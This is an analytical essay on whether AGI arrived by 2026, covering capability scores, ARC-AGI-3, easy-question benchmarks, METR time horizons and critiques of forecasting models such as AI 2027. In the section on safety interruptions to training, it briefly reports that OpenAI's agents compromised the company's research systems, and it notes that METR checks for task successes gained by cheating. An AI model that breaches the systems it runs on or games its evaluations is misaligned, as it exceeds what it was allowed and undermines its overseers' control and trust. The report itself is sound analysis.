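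Morris and colleagues largely agreed with this on the facts. They rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, meaning it was about as good as an unskilled person across many tasks. The dispute was over whether to drop the word "Emerging". The word is worth keeping for anyone using the forecasts, because a general AI can't replace programmers or researchers if it does their jobs badly.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, thought the claim was false. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared it to a hope from the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer, and added that computer vision was still far from solved in 2023.

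Critics also had more specific objections: GPT-4 planned badly, it forgot each conversation once it ended, and its test scores might be inflated because its training data could have included the questions or very similar ones.

### How GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues put numbers on the second and third objections. They split each of their ten abilities into narrower ones, each worth a fixed number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points:

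- 4 for induction, which means finding the rule behind some examples
- 2 for deduction
- 2 for working out what other people believe
- 1 for planning, such as fitting a two-week trip to three cities around the available flights
- 1 for picking up an unstated rule from feedback

GPT-4 got none of these points. GPT-5, released in 2025, got seven, including the one for planning.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
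|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Of the 30 points gained, 12 came from handling images and sound, which the scored version of GPT-4 could not do at all. Most of the rest came from mathematics, reasoning and writing. Neither model could store new memories. Ordinary tests of this include recalling the name of somebody the user introduced yesterday or a formatting rule from earlier in the week. Users can partly hide the weakness by pasting everything relevant into a very long prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context.

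The totals are less exact than they look. There is no fixed exam, so graders test the model on each kind of task with the best tests they can find and decide whether it passes. Another grader could reach a different total. The equal weights are also a choice. To address the first objection, about inflated scores, Hendrycks and colleagues can only advise graders to reword questions and see whether the model still gets them right.

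In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only these two models. A straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029, close to several of the forecasts. This is weak support for those forecasts, because a straight line fits any two points and the scores for three of the ten abilities had not changed.

### What changed by 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The most informative test of it was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the leading models of the time. Four months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a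 second one.

The two setups differed in what Astra could remember. In the standard one, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The second used OpenAI's own tools, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In that setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should be able to manage in the standard setup. But people don't forget what they were thinking between moves, so the second setup is arguably a fairer comparison with humans.

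Either way, the result largely answers the old objection about planning, but it is a much weaker answer to the one about memory. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of each game but could not build on it from one task to the next.

AI has surpassed nearly all human experts in mathematics. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also made with AI. Memorisation can't explain these results, because no proofs had been published.

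But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a stronger internal model, not Astra, found the Navier–Stokes proof. Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. This matters for any definition that requires one system to do everything, because combining the best results of several systems makes each of them look more capable than it is.

Astra's own results are very uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an AI can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6%, and on AutomationBench it scored 41.4%. (These are the company's own figures, and some of them moved. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found five changed numbers. Astra's hallucination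 rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back again.)

### Easy questions

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026) that he was sure there were "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Two months later, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published a benchmark of such things, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). It has 136 simple questions, each in four slightly different versions, for a total of 544. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

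The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. If its mistakes had been random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given only about 70% (0.978¹⁶). It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Weaker models were less consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer measure.

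The human results don't support reading the 86% figure as a sign that AI is less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues gave the original version of each question to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools and got 90.8% right. The five best models all scored higher. The people did not repeat the test, but if their mistakes were random, someone with that score would get four versions of a question all right only about 68% of the time (0.908⁴), even with one try at each.

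The choice of questions skews the comparison, tending to raise human scores and lower model scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved and at least one earlier model had got wrong.

A safer conclusion is that AI and people fail at different things. On the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision (84%), the models' worst area, and worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%), where the models were nearly perfect. An AI judge classified about 73% of the models' wrong answers as errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. A second judge from another company put the share at 72%. Extra thinking time hardly helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical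 questions and by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Marcus' remark about computer vision has therefore held up better than most criticisms from 2023.

Memorised answers also remain a concern, though a milder one. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle although the question had changed a key detail.

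### Long and physical work

*Humanity's First Exam* tests one answer at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a system can do a job that lasts for months. Huxiu reports that Astra can work on its own for days on projects that combine several kinds of work. But while it can complete 12-hour tasks 50% of the time, it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 70 minutes.

The same article describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave without much thought, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The shop must have opened by May 2026, so most or all of the losses came before Astra's release. This is only one shop, and many human owners lose money in their first months. Still, paying rent late and approving leave carelessly don't look like failures of the kind of intelligence that exams measure. Each decision is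 easy, but the manager has to keep making them while remembering the earlier ones.

AI systems also still fell short of experts on some short tasks in 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that, as of May, the best human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were ahead of individual AI systems. The humans had won every quarterly contest by a large margin, although the AI systems were catching up.

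Physical work is further behind, or at least much less tested. Some of the proposed AGI tests that AGI Society lists need a robot, such as the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't show whether a system could pass such a test. Even Elon Musk left out physical work when he predicted in September 2026 that AI would be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027.

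### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

The most carefully argued claim came before Astra, in a *Nature* commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a fourth researcher, who wrote that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems already had general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, their case depends on comparing AI fairly with people and clearing up confusions about what general intelligence means. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had crossed that line about three months earlier, according to Hale's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (2026).

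The claims about AGI that got the most attention came in the week of Astra's release. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*; Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Elsewhere he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society notes that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

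Brockman was right about the contract. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) explains that under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel would have had to confirm AGI, and its decision would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, so OpenAI could talk about AGI without legal consequences. Huang had a more obvious interest, since his post also mentioned how many Nvidia processors had trained Astra and how many more were on the way.

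Others disagreed, for different reasons. ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, wrote "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that nobody could establish the claim without a stable definition. Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up earlier with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. The two had agreed that an AI's ability to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

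Two pioneers of AGI research asked for more than human-level performance. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Few people would pass that test. Ben Goertzel said that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. That last criticism is hard to reconcile with the mathematics results, although those came mostly from other systems.

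Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, labelled Astra "Proto-AGI", arguing that the public evidence did not show open-ended invention or superiority at most economically valuable work. That judgement is reasonable, but the label then covers both GPT-4, which got no points for reasoning, and a system that learns new games in fewer moves than most people.

### Which definitions AI has met

The table shows how each definition stood in December 2026, judged on public evidence. The companies also have stronger systems they have not released.

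| Definition | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as breadth alone (Emerging AGI) | Met in 2023 | Skill is not required |
| Competent AGI | Arguably met on short tasks | Weak evidence on long ones |
| OpenAI's charter | Not shown | Must beat people at most economically valuable work |
| OpenAI's five levels | Fourth level met, fifth not | AI makes discoveries but has not run an organisation well |
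| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | Met only in mathematics, if at all | Needs Nobel-level ability in most relevant fields |
| Automated Coder | No public sign of it | No leading company has said it would sooner lose its programmers than its AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not met | OpenAI's easier target is still set for 2028 |
| TED-AI | Not met | Must fully automate 95% of remote jobs |
| Ten-ability AGI | Not met | No lasting memory |
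| LEAP's AGI | Not met | Must beat strong professionals in every office occupation |

Competent AGI is the most borderline level. It requires AI to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Astra learns unfamiliar games faster than the median player, and the best models beat the human testers on simple questions and nearly everyone at mathematics. AI arguably reached this level in 2026 if "tasks" means things that take an hour, but arguably didn't if it means a month's work for a bookkeeper or a shop manager. Most of the disagreement about Astra arises because Morris and colleagues didn't specify the length of the tasks.

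An AI that is reliable for only about an hour at a time clearly falls short of the definitions based on whole jobs. A TED-AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs, and LEAP's definition allows no occupation as an exception.

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when a single system will pass a set of tests that seemed hard in January 2020, and the answer can depend heavily on one awkward requirement. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School wrote in February 2026 that models had met several of the requirements, and a Blockchain News headline about his post named an old Atari game as the only one left. The forecasters' median date was February 2027 in 2025. By 2026 it had moved later, to June 2028, but that summer it moved earlier again, to September 2027, with a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. The question was still open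 then, months after Andreessen had said that AI had passed full AGI. The median for Metaculus' more demanding AGI question was November 2030.

AI that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem is unlikely to need another year to master an Atari game. The median probably includes the time it will take someone to run all the tests on one system and publish the results, which no company has much reason to do. It is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do.

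## What has to continue for AI to handle longer and longer tasks?

The AI systems of 2026 can reliably do tasks that take a person about an hour. To take over a whole job, they would have to manage weeks or months of work. Forecasters who expect this before 2030 assume that pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time and agent software will all keep improving what the systems can do.

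### The four inputs

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. Larger models trained on more text generally do better, but they need more chips and electricity. The extra 50 gigawatts that Anthropic wanted for the AI industry by 2027 is about the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Money may run out before electricity does, because companies like OpenAI depend on investors who will wait years for a profit.

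Better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers multiply a model's training computation by the gains from better algorithms and call the product "effective compute", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A company with a fixed number of chips can still make progress, though more slowly.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Companies relied on it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trend curves on four measures of AI ability to see which best predicted later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning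 models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which allows only five tries at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no such speed-up, possibly because companies hadn't trained models for those conditions. The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

That speedup may be hard to repeat. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training computation, the company can increase it tenfold by using only 9% more computation in total. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Training on long tasks also takes a lot of computation, because an AI that works for days on one attempt gets only one score for it.

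Safety problems can interrupt this training too. In July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research systems and temporarily shut down the service it used to train them. In August, new security rules for its strongest models cut their share of the reinforcement learning chips by a further 59% in a week. Total chip use hardly fell, because other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

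A model can also use more computation while it answers, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches, but the price of each task limits this. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million. A company may think this worthwhile for AI researchers, but few would pay that much to automate a bookkeeper's job.

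The last input is the software around the model, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which gives it tools, keeps its notes and has it run tests. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* credits such programs, more than better models, with much of the improvement in AI's practical usefulness between April and December 2025. This software has no obvious physical limit, but it can only bring out abilities that the model already has. In Redwood Research's 2026 essay on software engineering (SWE), *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that his own software could make up for the AI's tendency to stop too early, but that the AI's poor judgement about research remained his biggest obstacle.

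### How METR measures task length

Forecasters usually track the combined effect of these inputs with METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
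2. The AI attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for successes that it got by cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives the AI's chance of success at each task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These make k about 0.8. GPT-5 should then succeed at 26% of eight-hour tasks, and it should reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

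The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Success varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are based on the time needed by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an experienced colleague would often be faster. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

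### How fast horizons have grown

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate for GPT-5. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
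| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress in 2025 was faster than this six-year average. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, compared with 185 days in 2024. With the larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

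Some of this speedup comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier estimates and raising the later one made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. There is also little data for some task lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

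Two later analyses tested the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

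The leading models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and early 2025, which may exaggerate how much progress sped up after 2023. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed, which was all above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in nine months, or once in less than four months.

Since then METR's tests have been too short for the best models. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Opus 4.6's horizon could therefore be between five and 66 hours. That spring the newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

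METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, states that growth remained exponential for some abilities, but that the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

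Even here there was some progress. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. (The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff.)

### From hours to months

If an AI had an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026, the horizon would have to grow about 56-fold to reach a work-month, or 167 hours. That is about 5.8 doublings (log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8). At four months per doubling, this would take 23 months, until March 2028, and at seven months per doubling it would take 41 months, until September 2029.

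The dates also depend on the starting point. Reaching a work-month from GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in September 2026 takes 7.2 doublings, which changes the two dates to early 2029 and late 2030.

These calculations assume that the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, roughly as in *AI 2027*, the results are very different:

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | 7 months each | 4 months each | 4 months, then 15% less each time |
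|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | 41 months | 23 months | 16 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months | 21 months |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | 89 months | 51 months | 23 months |

In the last column, going from a work-month to ten work-years adds only seven months, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 4 / 0.15 ≈ 27 months. With this much acceleration, the forecast date hardly depends on how long a horizon AI needs to replace programmers. The required horizon matters more to forecasters who assume a constant doubling time, because each extra doubling adds several months to their forecasts.

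Greenblatt gives a reason to take an infinite horizon seriously. An AI that always noticed and repaired its own mistakes could finish a task of any length, so past some level of skill each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last. The data don't settle whether AI has reached that level in general. According to METR, a constant doubling time fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date. A year later, Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also predicted well, although a trend with a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived did best overall. Constant doubling and accelerating growth are hard to tell apart over a year or two, but they give very different dates for a ten-year horizon.

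### Horizons on real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that all these projections start from the wrong numbers. He compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs at work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, benchmarks implied that AI could handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data showed, and 41 times as long as Google's showed. The task length projected in *AI 2027* was more than 110 times the internal figure at both companies.

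Naam estimated his benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into METR horizons. For the best AI of 1 September 2026, this gives 26.7 hours at 80% success, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must then be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

An 80% horizon of twelve minutes is surprisingly short, given the other results OpenAI published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, at least ten times the 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tests, the ratio was only 5.5. So success depends less on task length in OpenAI's own work than in METR's tests, and agents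 fail at many short tasks while finishing many long ones.

One of three objections that Naam answers in an addendum is that impossible tasks would produce this pattern. For example, a researcher might ask for an analysis of data that the company never collected. If 20% of requests are like that, no AI can succeed on more than 80%. If 15% are, then with a success curve like GPT-5's, the 80% horizon becomes 5.5 times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter.

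The 50% figures are therefore a fairer comparison, and they are much closer together. OpenAI's two or three hours is about a fifth of the 12 hours that Huxiu reported for Astra. Still, real jobs include impossible requests, which a good employee would notice and report.

Another objection is that ECI may be the wrong index, since a model's score can rise because it gets better at mathematics, without a matching gain on long software tasks. The conversion also yields a horizon well beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably before its November update. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is compared with Astra's reported 70 minutes instead, the ratio falls from 133 to about six, so most of Naam's largest ratio seems to come from the extrapolation. This weakens his case against METR's measurements but supports his case against people who extend them with an index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2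 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also supports the case against extending them. It tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Cotra reports that METR found Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. But Anthropic hasn't published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't check whether its agents do better on ordinary work. OpenAI's and Google's figures are close to each other, and Anthropic would have to be very unusual to reach the benchmark horizons.

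Naam's claim about growth matters more to the forecasts than any of these ratios. A fixed gap delays the forecast dates by a fixed amount. A 33-fold gap, for example, is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If the gap widens, the delay keeps growing, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied.

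Four months is a short period, though, and the work changed during it. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were handing over higher-level and longer tasks than before, so a two-hour task in October may have been harder than one in June. OpenAI also relied on an AI classifier to judge success and on estimates of how long a person would have taken. Human help also made the agents look more capable. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, whereas the AI works alone on METR's tests.

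### Tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt estimated a large gap in the opposite direction. He put the 50% horizon of publicly available models in March 2026 at between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, when he had expected only four times. He predicted that their 90% horizon on such tasks would be much shorter, at hours or days even at the end of 2026.

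The AI can do this because it can test its own work. It writes tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats, so a bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. By his estimate, the AI did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features, and the code was poor. He had spent an hour or two writing instructions and sometimes had to tell the AI to keep going. He didn't say what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat the trial.

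The estimates for 2026 now run from minutes to years:

| Kind of work | Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Easily checked software (Greenblatt, March) | 50% | A month to several years |
| METR's tests (Opus 4.6, February) | 50% | About 12 hours |
| Research tasks inside OpenAI (November) | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| Work inside OpenAI (from Naam's ratio) | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Work inside Google (from Naam's ratio) | 80% | About 9 minutes |

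Before OpenAI and Google published their data, Greenblatt had also estimated that horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. His estimate is fairly close to the factor of five at 50% success and far below 33.

Greenblatt got much less from the AI on a research task, which was to improve something that experts had already optimised heavily. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly through small adjustments, because it was bad at finding good ideas and at choosing between them. A company can lengthen the tasks its AI completes without training a better model, by writing cheap tests for more of its work. Greenblatt thinks this suits research tools and fast versions of precisely specified experiments. A choice of research direction is much harder to test, because checking it may take months and an expensive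 training run.

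## How do forecasters date the point at which AI can replace programmers?

Forecasters can use METR's time horizons to date the replacement of programmers only if they also decide how long a horizon is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo has asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or AI would need a hundred-year one, and no experiment can settle this in advance. The AI Futures Project has built two full models around this problem. In August 2026 it added two ways of dating the Automated Coder (AC) that don't depend on time horizons.

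### The model behind *AI 2027*

The first model, from April 2025, forecast the superhuman coder, a harder milestone than the AC. One of its two methods added up the gaps between good test scores and real programming. The other extended METR's trend. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, worked through the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) and found these steps:

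1. Start from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months.
2. Decide whether later doublings take equally long or get faster. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to faster and faster doublings, and 10% to a slowdown.
3. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the limitations of METR's tests.
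4. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, then shorten the total because AI will help with the research.

In the accelerating version, where the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting horizon. With T = 4.5 and α = 0.1, the bracket reaches zero after 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite. Before any help from AI, the two thresholds give these waiting times:

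| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

If the doublings accelerate, Lifland's much longer threshold adds only eight months.

### What titotal found

The accelerating curve was the main focus of titotal's criticism because it becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. A forecast is flawed if its most likely date stays the same for an AI that can do almost nothing.

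When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3–30%. titotal also found that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the set of AI-research tasks, but had used judgement to set the date when AI would master it.

The most embarrassing mistake was that *AI 2027* illustrated its forecast with a curve of rising time horizons that its forecasting model had not produced. The caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, and the graph showed the latest AI at 30 minutes instead of 15. The graph also left out the two oldest AI systems, which fitted the curve badly. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later shared versions of it, in Kokotajlo's case to show that a new AI model was on trend. Lifland checked the curve against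 simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal $500. They still thought a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model gave a median of 2029 or 2030, depending on the method, but put the chance of that outcome at roughly 25–40%. They estimated that even someone who ruled out built-in acceleration should put the chance above 10%.

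*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. This objection has some merit, because the data can't determine the shape of the curve. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A forecaster therefore has to choose between them on other grounds, so the simulation's probabilities largely reflect the forecaster's own judgement. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the inputs to his existing beliefs "to some extent".

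### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model, which replaced an earlier model in December 2025, ties time horizons to effective compute instead of to the calendar. The forecast date moves later if companies run short of chips or researchers, and earlier if AI speeds up research.

With Lifland's inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

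- **About two years:** AI helps less with research before it can fully automate coding. The old model ignored the tendency of further improvements to get harder, and it also had a bug that exaggerated the early speedup.
- **About one year:** new estimates of other inputs, mainly those for time horizons.
- **About one year:** slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff.
- **About one year:** experiments need computing power as well as researchers.

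Most of this shift came from better modelling, not from new facts about AI. The first model's probability ranges gave no indication that its builders would soon move its central date by five years.

The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. With a constant doubling time, Kokotajlo's date for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. If he also shortened the doubling time to four months, to match the most recent trend, the date came back to 2030. Lifland, who now gives a 90% probability that the doublings accelerate, told AXRP that he chose the strength of the acceleration by estimating how much harder some jumps in task length are than others. He made these estimates without looking at what they implied for the curve, then fitted the curve to them, while also giving some weight to past data.

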